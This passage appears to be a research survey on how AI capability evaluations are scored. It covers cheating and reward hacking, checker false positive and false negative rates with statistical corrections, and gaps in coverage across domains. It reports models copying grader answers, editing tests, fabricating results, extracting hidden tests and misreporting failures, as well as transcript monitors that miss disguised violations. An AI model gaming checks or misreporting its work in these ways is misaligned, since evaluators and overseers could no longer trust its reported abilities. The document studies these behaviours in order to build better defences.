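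METR (2026) had to decide how to count cheating attempts when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates the length of software task, measured by how long a person needs to complete it, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded the cheating attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding attempts left no data for several of the long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

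METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This is sensible because a recorded success should show that the agent can do the task, and a copied answer doesn't show that. The rule also means that agents and their developers gain nothing from an exploit. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends automatic failure where rule-breaking is common, and suggests that evaluators find and discard the affected runs where it is rare.

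Scoring a hacked pass as a failure implies that the agent could not do the task, which a hacked pass does not show. One of Thaman's tasks was to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. When the file was no longer available, o3 solved the task without cheating, so listing log analysis as one of its failure modes would have been wrong. In an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, this kind of error could make a model seem safer than it is.

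When an agent passes a check by hacking it, the pass is misleading evidence of the intended skill, though it does show another behaviour, which in o3's case was finding and using answers meant for the grader. Thaman therefore scores correctness and exploitation separately, so a run can be both correct and exploitative. This scoring also covers a case in EvilGenie where Gemini changed the test script but submitted a program that passed the original one.

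A capability record could label hacked passes separately. It should not count them towards a discovered capability or record them as a failure mode. If they could change the verdict on a task, the scientist should close the loophole and run the task again. The behaviour can have its own entry, which should record how the agent passed the check and whether the instructions prohibited that method. CAISI discovered that it had never told models not to look up walkthroughs for its hacking puzzles. Looking one up was still no evidence of hacking skill, but the missing instruction made it weaker evidence that the models would break a rule.

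### Keeping the agent away from the grader

Thaman tested four defences separately and together:

| Environment | Runs with a detected exploit |
|---|---|
| No added defences | 6.5% |
| Randomised intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Fewer files within the agent's reach | 4.1% |
| Protected grader and strict output format | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The success rate hardly changed, at 83.2% without the defences and 82.8% with all of them. Each defence blocked different ways of cheating, so the combination worked much better than any one alone. CAISI has also moved its coding evaluations fully offline so that agents cannot look up later versions of the code they have to fix.

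The 0.8% covers only exploits that Thaman's rules could detect. A manual check of 50 runs that the rules had cleared found no missed exploits, but with a sample that small, up to about 6% of cleared runs could still contain one. At that rate, undetected exploits in the unprotected environment could have been almost as common as detected ones. Blocking known exploits may also lead agents to find new ones. Rogero describes agents from the Qwen team that found other commands when the team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a code-hosting site.

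### Hidden tests and recomputation

Hiding the tests reduced passes on ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks to almost zero. The few remaining passes came mostly from programs that tried to allow for unexpected tests, so a pass when the tests are hidden is weak evidence of cheating. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still special-case them.

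A test is hidden only if the agent's code cannot reveal it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had used intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. Any trial runs that the score function allows should therefore be kept separate from the final tests.

Hidden tests can also show how far visible ones overstate a result. In SpecBench, agents build programs such as databases. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden ones check combinations that the instructions also require. Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests, but its pass rate on the hidden ones was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap. The memorised compiler was clearly an exploit, but a gap can also come from unfinished work, such as a database that handles two commands separately but not together.

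Recomputing a result from the submitted work catches agents that fake success. In another of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero submitted an empty model file and invented figures. The checker in its workspace accepted them because it checked only that a file and some numbers were present, but recomputing the accuracy on hidden data exposed the fabrication. Helff and colleagues' renamed puzzles similarly test whether the submitted rule actually solves the puzzle. Recomputation does not distinguish a correct answer the agent found from one it copied, so it would not have caught o3's use of the stored identifiers.

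### Impossible variants and a way to stop

Researchers can make an impossible version of a task by changing one expected result so that it contradicts the instructions. A correct solution to the original task and an empty submission should both fail this version. Zhong and colleagues discarded 8.8% of their SWE-bench tasks with one altered test, and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests, because either the correct solution or the empty submission passed.

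If an agent passes the twin, its passes on the original are worth checking more closely, though it may have passed the original honestly. Difficulty may also affect cheating differently on the twin. Agents in ImpossibleBench cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks, while Thaman's cheated more on hard tasks. Both results make sense if difficulty makes honest work less attractive but a project's complexity makes exploits harder to find.

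Letting the agent report a faulty task cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. In capability discovery, the reports would also help find broken checkers.

The effect of instructions is less predictable. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but o3's was still 33% with the strictest wording. Rogero reports results from an earlier METR experiment in which a model hacked 80% of the time, and the rate was the same when METR asked it not to cheat. When METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95%.

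### Transcript review

A reviewer who reads the transcript, the full record of an agent's actions, can catch exploits that leave a result that looks correct. There are usually too many transcripts for people to read, so the reviewer is normally a model. The verdict then depends partly on a model judge again, even if a program computed the score.

Zhong and colleagues tested two such reviewers, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, on transcripts that contained known violations. The reviewers detected 86% to 89% of the violations on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case, an agent made its code satisfy a false test and described this as backward compatibility, and the reviewer accepted the explanation. Current models would probably catch more, but they also have to review more capable agents.

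CAISI found that its reviewers became more reliable when they had the intended solution and examples of what to flag. It also combines the verdicts of several models and has people check the results. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes.

Thaman's rules can detect from a log, without a model, whether an agent opened a forbidden file or changed a protected one. A model can then review the remaining passes for special-casing and other exploits that no rule covers. If the model can only withdraw passes, it cannot add false positives, but it can still reject honest work, so someone should check any objection that would change the record.

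## How checker errors change the list of discovered capabilities

Every wrong verdict either adds to the list a capability the subject lacks or leaves out one it has. How much this distorts the list depends on how often the checker makes each kind of mistake and on how many of the tasks the subject can do.

### From the measured rate to the true one

Let *p* be the share of the subject's submissions that are correct. The false positive rate *a* is the share of wrong submissions that the checker accepts, and the false negative rate *b* is the share of correct ones that it rejects. The measured success rate *m* counts the correct submissions that pass and the wrong ones that slip through:

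*m* = (1 − *b*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

Yin and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's checkers in VerifierBench accepted 67.4% of the correct submissions and rejected 94.6% of the wrong ones, which gives realistic values of 0.054 for *a* and 0.326 for *b*. If half of a subject's submissions are correct, the measured rate is 0.054 + 0.62 × 0.5, or about 0.36.

The two kinds of error cancel out when *p* equals *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 14% here. The measured rate is too high for subjects with a lower *p* and too low for those with a higher one. A perfect subject would score 67.4%. With a lenient judge, the errors cancel out at a much higher *p*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with an *a* of 0.3 and a *b* of 0.1, which overstates the accuracy of every model whose true accuracy is below 75%.

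Anyone who knows the two error rates can undo the distortion by solving the equation for *p*:

*p* = (*m* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

In the example, (0.364 − 0.054)/0.62 gives back 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, where *p* is the share of people who have a disease. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid test for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which an earlier study estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

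### When the correction fails

If *a* and *b* add up to 1, the formula divides by zero. The checker then passes correct and wrong submissions equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about *p*. The simplest case is a checker that rejects everything, with an *a* of 0 and a *b* of 1. The correction can therefore fix an average over many tasks, but it cannot recover *p* for a single task family whose checker always returns 0.

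A small denominator is nearly as bad, because it magnifies every error in the other numbers. The human survey in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* implies that ACD's scoring passed 79% of wrong submissions and failed 8% of correct ones, which leaves a denominator of 0.13. At those rates, a fall of 40 percentage points in the true success rate lowers the measured rate by only 5 points. This may explain why ACD's measured success rate barely fell on harder tasks. The real denominator is probably larger, though, because the raters also made mistakes.

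The formula can also give an impossible answer. With GPT-6 Astra's error rates, a measured rate of 80% would correspond to a true rate of 120%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but otherwise the error rates do not apply to these tasks or this subject.

A checker's error rates on one model often don't apply to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied model judges on exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's denominator was 0.38 when it graded Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates for both models reversed a comparison between them, and the error did not show in the confidence interval. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier with no reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but 17% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter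 of the problems, but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

Pooling different kinds of check causes the same trouble within a single subject. GPT-6 Astra's error rates in VerifierBench varied widely with what its checkers inspected. The last two columns show what would happen to a subject that truly succeeds half the time on each kind of task:

| What the checker inspects | *a* | *b* | Measured rate | Rate after correction with the pooled *a* and *b* |
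|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to software tools | 0.098 | 0.072 | 51% | 74% |
| The state of an environment | 0.019 | 0.690 | 16% | 18% |
| Changes to code | 0.025 | 0.217 | 40% | 56% |

The pooled correction gives the right overall average but makes the subject look far better at calling tools than at changing the state of an environment. The correction makes the tool-call figure, which was nearly correct, far less accurate.

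### Rare capabilities

A list of discovered capabilities can contain many false entries even when the measured success rate is close to the true rate, and correcting the rate does not reveal which entries are false. Suppose a subject can solve 50 of 1,000 tasks, and the checker wrongly passes 3% of the unsolved tasks and wrongly fails 20% of the solved ones. It records 40 real capabilities and 28.5 false ones (3% of 950), so about 42% of the recorded capabilities are false. The measured success rate is 6.9%, less than two percentage points above the true 5%.

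The general formula for the false share is

*a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *b*)*p*].

This is 1 minus what *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines as the positive predictive value, the chance that someone with a positive test has the disease. The same checker gives very different results for subjects of different strength:

| Tasks truly solved | False entries among recorded capabilities | False entries among recorded failures |
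|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42% | 1% |
| 50% | 4% | 17% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 80% |

Recorded successes need checking when the subject is weak or the tasks are very hard. When the subject solves nearly everything, most of the recorded failure modes are the checker's mistakes, which is consistent with the many disputed rejections in ACD's survey.

### Why five attempts do not fix the checker

ACD's rule of three successes in five attempts would help a great deal if the checker's errors were independent. Suppose the 3% and 20% applied afresh on each attempt, and the subject gave a correct answer every time to the tasks it can solve and a wrong one every time to the others. If each attempt passes with probability *q*, the chance of at least three passes in five is

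10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵.

The chance of being listed is about 0.026% for an unsolved task, where *q* is 0.03, and 94% for a solved task, where *q* is 0.8. Out of 1,000 tasks, the list would contain about 47 real capabilities and 0.25 false ones, so about 0.5% of its entries would be false.

But a deterministic checker gives the same submission the same verdict every time. If the stored answer is wrong and the subject makes the same mistake on all five attempts, all five pass. With such errors, the false share stays at 42%, and the false entries have perfect scores, so they look more convincing than a real capability with three passes.

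Actual checkers fall between these extremes because a subject can word its answer differently each time. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), Xin measured the correlation of 0.53 that Gupta and Joshi cite, using eight answers from a small Qwen model to each of 24,998 mathematics questions. By a standard formula from survey statistics, eight such answers carry as much information about the error rate as

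8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

independent ones. Five attempts with the same correlation would be worth about 1.6. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units written as text but 0.69 for answers with square roots. Some of it may come from differences in how hard the questions were, which Xin did not separate from the effect of the answer's form.

Unlike extra attempts, a second checker can reduce the false share. If two checkers had the error rates above and erred independently, requiring both to pass would reduce the false share to 2.6%. It would also lose 18 of the 50 real capabilities, compared with 10 for one checker. The benefit shrinks if the same scientist writes both checkers and misreads the task the same way both times.

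### Which way different checks err

Whether the record contains too many capabilities or too few depends on the direction of the errors. In their synthesis of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi looked for a pattern across types of checker. They concluded that the direction depends on what the checker tests and who built it, and that the type alone does not settle it. Their examples show why:

| Check | More common error | Evidence in the synthesis |
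|---|---|---|
| Rules that match a final answer | Rejects correct work | Recall fell as low as 0.35 on general-science questions |
| Original tests for MBPP | Accepts wrong work | They passed 15.3% of samples that longer test suites rejected, though only about half of those were really wrong |
| Repair tests written by a model | Rejects correct work | 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference patch |
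| A rule that tests only predicted labels | Accepts wrong work | One model listed labels instead of finding a rule on up to 74% of hard puzzles |
| Prompted model judges | Accepts wrong work | Single symbols or stock opening phrases fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score answers | Rejects correct work | It rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted 2.0% of wrong ones |

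The table shows test suites, fixed rules and models each making both kinds of error, rejecting good work and accepting bad work. The kind of error depends on whether the checker's condition is narrower or wider than the task. A checker that requires an answer to match a particular string will reject correct answers written differently, because its condition is narrower than correctness. If the task is to submit a general rule but the checker only tests whether the predicted labels are right, the condition is too wide, and submissions without a general rule can pass.

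People and models tend to write different conditions into a checker. Developers who want to confirm one fix may test too little, whereas a model may add requirements that the task never stated. The evidence for the claim about models is thinner, since the synthesis relies mainly on one study of model-written tests. VerifierBench supports that claim only if its results include the checkers that reject everything, so a project that discards such checkers should measure again whether the rest more often accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones.

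The synthesis covers checkers that supply training rewards. Because the underlying studies use different models and standards, Gupta and Joshi compare the directions of the errors, not their sizes.

### Random and systematic errors

Two checkers with the same error rates can do different amounts of harm. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the submission is correct. An error is systematic if its probability depends on something else about the task or the submission, such as the format of the answer.

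Researchers trained small models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately introduced several kinds of error into an exact checker. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. When the checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese.

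Systematic false positives did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to use the word and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text with an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report that this model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with the exact checker. The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. A checker that accepted wrong answers only on one side of the true value accepted fewer of them at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm.

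All of this evidence comes from training, where a model changes in response to the verdicts. A subject in capability discovery normally stays the same from one attempt to the next, so a faulty checker cannot make its abilities collapse. But an overall error rate can still hide a pattern in the errors in a capability record. Thirty false entries scattered over 1,000 tasks slightly inflate every category. If all 30 come from a faulty function that the scientist reused in its geometry tasks, the record may show a skill in geometry that the subject does not have.

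Because the scientist builds on earlier successes, a lenient checker could also lead to more families with the same fault. Egashira and colleagues did not test this, but the possibility is a good reason to search the archive for copies of any checker found to be faulty.

### Estimating the error rates

The error rates *a* and *b* should come from the subject's own submissions, because a checker that handles the scientist's examples perfectly may fail on another model's writing style. The most direct way to audit a capability list is to draw entries at random and have someone decide whether each success is real, which estimates the share of false successes without a correction formula. Estimating *a* and *b* also requires a sample of the rejected submissions.

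Labels can be wrong too, so an auditor should support them with evidence that others can check. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 software tasks in which two models looked for faulty tests. A suspicion counted only if running code confirmed it, by showing either that the tests rejected a reasonable alternative fix or that a counterexample broke a patch that had passed them.

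Surprising results should get a disproportionately large share of the labels. A pass on a task that the subject had little chance of solving is more likely to be a false positive than a pass on an easy one. Surprising failures should also get extra labels. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checkers for a set of software tasks. Of these defects, 24 caused false negatives and two caused false positives. The project's researchers had at first blamed the model for 27 of the 28. One of the defects that caused false positives was a 90% threshold, which gave full marks for 12 correct designs out of 13.

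Oversampling surprising capabilities distorts the estimated share of false entries unless the auditor weights the results. Suppose a list has 200 capabilities, 20 of them surprising. The auditor checks all 20 and finds 8 false, then checks 18 of the other 180 and finds 1 false. The unweighted rate is 9 out of 38, or 24%. But each of the 18 ordinary entries represents ten ordinary entries on the list, so the estimate for the whole list is (8 + 10)/200, or 9%.

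Every estimate needs an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in *a* and *b*. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 labelled submissions, even with an unlimited number of unlabelled ones. They suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then labelling more of whichever group, correct or wrong submissions, contributes more uncertainty. With the error rates from the rare-capability example, their formula gives a ratio of about eight labelled wrong submissions to each labelled correct one.

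Attempts at tasks in the same family share a checker, so an auditor learns more from one attempt in each of 50 families than from five attempts in each of ten. The interval should account for this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a similar problem because its many pairs of review comments were about the same 82 papers. The study drew whole papers at random 10,000 times, varied the judge's error rates with each draw, and took the middle 95% of the corrected results as its interval. An auditor of a capability record can draw whole task families in the same way.

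The record should give *a* and *b*, with intervals, for each subject and each kind of check, along with the share of attempts that ended in "no verdict". If a kind of check has too few labelled submissions for a useful interval, reporting its raw score with a warning is more honest than correcting the score with another kind's error rates.

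## Which tasks and domains executable checks leave out

Error rates exist only for tasks that have a checker. If the scientist cannot write one, the task may never reach the subject and so have no recorded result. Even a careful list of discovered capabilities can therefore give a lopsided picture of a model.

### What makes a task checkable

In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether an output is correct, and the difficulty of finding one is called the test oracle problem. In a 2015 survey of the problem, Barr, Harman and colleagues distinguished several kinds of oracle. Some come from a written specification. Others are derived from something that already exists, such as an older version of the program. Implicit oracles rely on general rules, such as the rule that a program should not crash. Without any of these, a person has to look at the output and decide whether it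 is correct.

A program can score a task that meets at least one of these conditions:

- The task has one short answer, such as a number or a name.
- A solution is much cheaper to verify than to find, as with a Sudoku.
- The work leaves behind a state that a program can read.
- The submission is itself something that runs.
- A formal language can express the goal.

Whether an executable check can score a task does not depend on the task's difficulty. Factoring a 300-digit number is far harder than writing a limerick, but a program can check the factors and cannot determine whether the limerick is funny.

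A checker can sometimes verify an answer that comes with no evidence. In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Blum and Kannan developed program checking, in which the checker tests an output by asking further questions of the program that produced it. One of their examples asks whether one network of points and lines can be turned into another just by renaming the points. A subject that answers yes can supply the new names, and a program can then compare the lines one by one, but a subject that answers no has no comparable evidence to supply.

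The score function can instead pick one of the two networks at random, shuffle its names, and ask the subject which network the shuffled copy came from. If the networks differ in more than their names, a subject that can tell them apart will always be right. If they differ only in their names, the copy contains no clue and the subject has to guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so the scientist doesn't need to know in advance whether the networks differ in more than their names.

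Some tasks appear to have one short answer but are ambiguous. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* gives an example in which GPT-4o had to transform the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." in three steps: reverse the order of the words, capitalise each word, and replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o answered "Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The", which Lu and colleagues present as a failure to follow basic instructions. But after the second step the text contains "Dog", not "dog", and Python's replacement command is case-sensitive. A program that carried out the steps literally would return exactly what GPT-4o wrote, so a check against that program's output would have marked the answer correct. The right verdict depends on what the instruction means, which the scientist has to settle before writing any check.

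### How much of ACD's archive a program could score

Lu and colleagues grouped the 1,330 families from ACD's main run into 25 clusters. The table below sorts the clusters by how well they suit executable checks. The sorting is an editorial judgment, not part of the paper. It relies only on the clusters' names, so individual tasks may belong elsewhere. The success rates come from ACD's automated scoring.

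| How far a program could score the tasks | Clusters | Families | GPT-4o's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly | Puzzles, code, spatial manipulation, advanced mathematics, visual patterns, proofs | 292 (22%) | 77% |
| In part | Creative generation mixed with logic puzzles, music, stories with constraints, data analysis, game design, diagrams | 416 (31%) | 88% |
| Hardly at all | Sensory description, scientific hypotheses, dialogue, history, idioms, strategy and ethics, legal texts, philosophy, humour, poetry, metaphor, how-to instructions, recipes | 622 (47%) | 96% |

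Even if every cluster in the middle row counted as checkable, nearly half of the archive would still need a judge. The largest cluster, with 185 families, is the hardest to place, but moving it to either of the other rows does not change the order of the success rates.

GPT-4o may be better at dialogue than at mathematics, but a lenient judge would produce the same pattern, and the human survey suggests that ACD's scoring was lenient. A run with the much weaker Llama 3 8B as the subject allows only a rough comparison, because the scientist adapted the tasks to each subject. Llama succeeded on 28% of the families in its puzzle cluster, against 70% for GPT-4o, but on 91% in humour, slightly above GPT-4o's 88%. It also came close to GPT-4o in the clusters for code (92% against 95%), where a program could check the work.

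Lu and colleagues also gave both models the same 1,330 families. Llama fell further behind on multi-step reasoning than on imaginative writing. That could mean small models write well, or that the judge accepts nearly any competent story. If the judge is that lenient, even a large collection of story tasks is a poor measure of the difference between two models.

The share of checkable tasks also depends on which model proposes them. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and GPT-4o still the subject, ACD found 2,873 new families in 46 clusters. Many families were more abstract, in clusters with names such as "Quantum-Inspired Linguistic Models and Applications". None of the 46 names describes ordinary programming or mathematics. The closest clusters cover quantum algorithms, cryptography (two clusters) and puzzles, and together contain about 4% of the families.

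One of Sonnet's tasks was to design a language for a species that navigates by echoes in a dark, watery world. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks are extremely difficult to score definitively and automatically. Requiring every score function to use code would have removed far more of Sonnet's archive than of GPT-4o's. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models to broaden coverage, but this requirement might remove the extra breadth before the subject attempted any tasks.

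Deciding which discoveries matter is also hard to automate. Participants in a survey by Lu and colleagues found about 37% of the tasks surprising, which was too many for surprise to be a useful filter. The researchers then asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, but it sometimes picked trivial successes and missed striking failures. In the end, they chose the paper's examples by hand.

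### Reshaping a task to fit a check

Researchers who have to check tasks with code can discard an unsuitable task or change it until code can check it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) took the second approach for scientific data analysis in *AutoSciBench*. Their system first writes a plan that names a field, a type of data and the analysis a task should require. It then decides how to build the data, the question and the answer, and runs code to compute the answer. Every question must have a unique answer in a fixed format so that a program can score it by exact match.

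One of the resulting tasks supplies DNA sequences from a tumour and from the same patient's healthy tissue. At 45 marked places, the DNA repeats a single letter many times, and the agent has to report how many of these repeats have become unstable in the tumour. Some of the others only look unstable, for instance because foreign DNA has contaminated the sample. Getting the right number takes real analysis, and the check compares two whole numbers.

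But the number reflects very little of that analysis. An agent that wrongly includes one marker and misses another will report the correct total and pass, while one that classifies 44 of the 45 correctly will fail. Asking for the list of unstable markers would catch the two cancelling mistakes and still allow an exact comparison. The list would not show why the agent ruled a marker out, which a biologist would want to know before relying on the result.

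AutoSciBench also selects for difficulty. The model that wrote a task attempts each draft three times, and the system revises the task for up to ten rounds, until a judge considers it verifiable and all three attempts fail. A wrong reference answer would also make all three attempts fail, so this process favours faulty tasks unless the judge notices the fault. On the computational biology tasks written by GPT-5.6 Sol, answers from a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, matched the reference 96% of the time, which suggests that faulty tasks were rare in that set. On those written by Claude Opus 4.8, its answers matched 81% of the time, and the other 19% could be faulty tasks, hard ones or a mixture.

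A task can be easy to verify without being trivial. Kim and colleagues had two models rate new tasks written by models, and the human-written benchmarks they started from, on a scale from 1 to 5. The human-written materials science questions, which concern a software library, got the highest rating of any set for verifiability (4.76) and the lowest for usefulness (1.49). In clinical imaging, however, GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks scored higher than the human-written ones on both verifiability (3.60 against 2.38) and usefulness (3.96 against 2.59). The two raters had also written the new tasks, so their ratings may be generous.

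The clinical questions changed most in the process. The original ones called for open-ended answers that a model had to grade, while the new ones have answers that a program can match. Writing a free-form assessment of a scan, as a clinician does, is a different task from giving a single exact answer about it, so success on one is only indirect evidence of success on the other. Each new question also cost between $22 and $114 to produce, compared with about ten cents for a round of ACD.

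OpenAI has similarly turned persuasion into two games between models that a program can score. In one, the model under test has to get its partner to say a secret codeword without the partner realising that this is the aim. In the other, it plays a con artist trying to get its partner to hand over money. A program can search the conversation for the codeword or add up the payments. Winning shows some skill at steering a conversation. But the partner is a model, and neither game tests whether the model can change a person's beliefs in a way that outlasts the conversation, so a model that loses both could still be good at writing propaganda.

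A fixed answer also limits what can count as a discovery. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) criticises scientific benchmarks that compare an agent's findings with those of a published study, because they cannot easily credit a well-supported claim that the study never made. If an agent finds a different but equally real effect in the study's data, the comparison records a failure. This is a serious loss for capability discovery, where an unexpected result may be more interesting than the stored one. *TruthInsightBench* instead has a model judge the evidence for whatever the agent claims, so it no longer uses an executable check.

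### Coverage of dangerous capabilities

Developers and government institutes test new models for abilities that could do serious harm. How much a program can check differs greatly between the main domains:

| Domain | What a program can check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | A captured secret, a reproduced crash | Choosing a target, deceiving its staff |
| AI research | The speed of code, the accuracy of a trained model | Choosing a worthwhile question, judging what a result means |
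| Biology | Answers to questions, computed predictions | Practical laboratory work |
| Manipulation | A codeword or payment in a game | Lasting effects on real people |

Cybersecurity suits executable checks best. In many tests, the agent must capture a flag, a secret string stored on the target machine. In others, such as those in the benchmark CyberGym (2025), it must write an input that triggers a known flaw. The checker runs the input on the flawed and repaired versions of the program, and accepts it only if the flawed version crashes and the repaired one does not. The checker needs no stored solution because a crash is an implicit oracle.

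Even so, a model can reach the maximum score on these tests. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A perfect score shows that the model can do everything in the test, but not how much more it can do.

In AI research, evaluators usually measure engineering. They might ask an agent to make a program faster or train a model to a certain accuracy, and then run the result. This method can also work for open-ended tasks if progress can be measured as a number. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. A new method could score well however it worked, so there was no list of acceptable inventions. The agents overstated their results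 in their write-ups, and a judge who read only those might have believed them.

Tests in biology consist mostly of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), for example, has 322 questions about practical problems in working with viruses. A program can compare the answers with a key, but an answer demonstrates knowledge, not the ability to carry out the work or guide a beginner through it. Testing that ability directly requires a laboratory, people and often weeks. Evaluators should not run such an experiment with a dangerous organism.

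Computational biology is easier to check because a program can compare a predicted structure with a measured one. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos 5.2 accurately modelled 28 of 34 capsids, the protein shells that can deliver gene therapies. Such a result is evidence of skill in biological design, but it doesn't measure the ability to cause harm or cover the laboratory steps that would follow.

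Manipulation has the least coverage. Its effects occur in people, who may not know that anyone has influenced them, and an experiment that manipulated its participants would need strict ethical limits. Companies have also disagreed about whether to treat it as a major risk. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September.

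These differences could lead an evaluator to mistake an unmeasured ability for an absent one. Suppose a scientist model proposes 100 tasks in each of the four domains and keeps only those for which it can write a sound checker. The subject then attempts the tasks that remain:

| Domain | Proposed | Kept | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| AI research | 100 | 60 | 20 |
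| Biology | 100 | 30 | 15 |
| Manipulation | 100 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose only two manipulation tasks survive the requirement for an executable check, and the subject fails both. A list of discovered capabilities might then have 40 entries for cybersecurity and none for manipulation. Someone who read only the list might conclude, on weak evidence, that the subject is a capable hacker but harmless in conversation. A subject that succeeds at half of all manipulation tasks would fail two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time. The two surviving tasks are also unlikely to be typical, because the scientist chose them for being easy to check.

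The same mistake can happen inside a domain. If all 15 biology passes came from questions with a stored answer, the entry should be "answers questions about virology", and the record should list laboratory guidance as untested. A record therefore needs at least three possible entries for an ability: succeeded, failed, or untested. ACD's archive cannot record an ability as untested, because a task enters it only after the subject has attempted it.

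### Well-specified tasks and ordinary work

Coverage matters for ordinary abilities too, because models may do best on the tasks that are easy to score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to judge success or failure, and that forecasts based on benchmarks overestimate what AI can do in practice. As evidence, Naam cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that the company's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark projections had implied.

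Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, and people graded the results against the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment.

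In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low an output limit for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A checker that only confirmed the experiment had run and produced a table would have accepted this. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's own designer made a simple one.

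Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models in November. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two models were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

A 65% score on Epoch's criteria is not directly comparable with 65% on a benchmark, and all the tasks come from one research group. Epoch would also hand over a task only if the model met every criterion, which is a high bar. It dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Still, the evidence supports a modest version of Naam's argument, that a model's results on well-specified tasks poorly predict how it will handle work that no one has specified yet.

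Work that is easy to check can still be hard for models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete real research tasks at the company on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In a breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Such code is easy to run and time, so it should suit an executable check better than monitoring does, yet it had the lowest success rate. Size, missing context and a complicated codebase can make a task hard whether or not its result can be checked.

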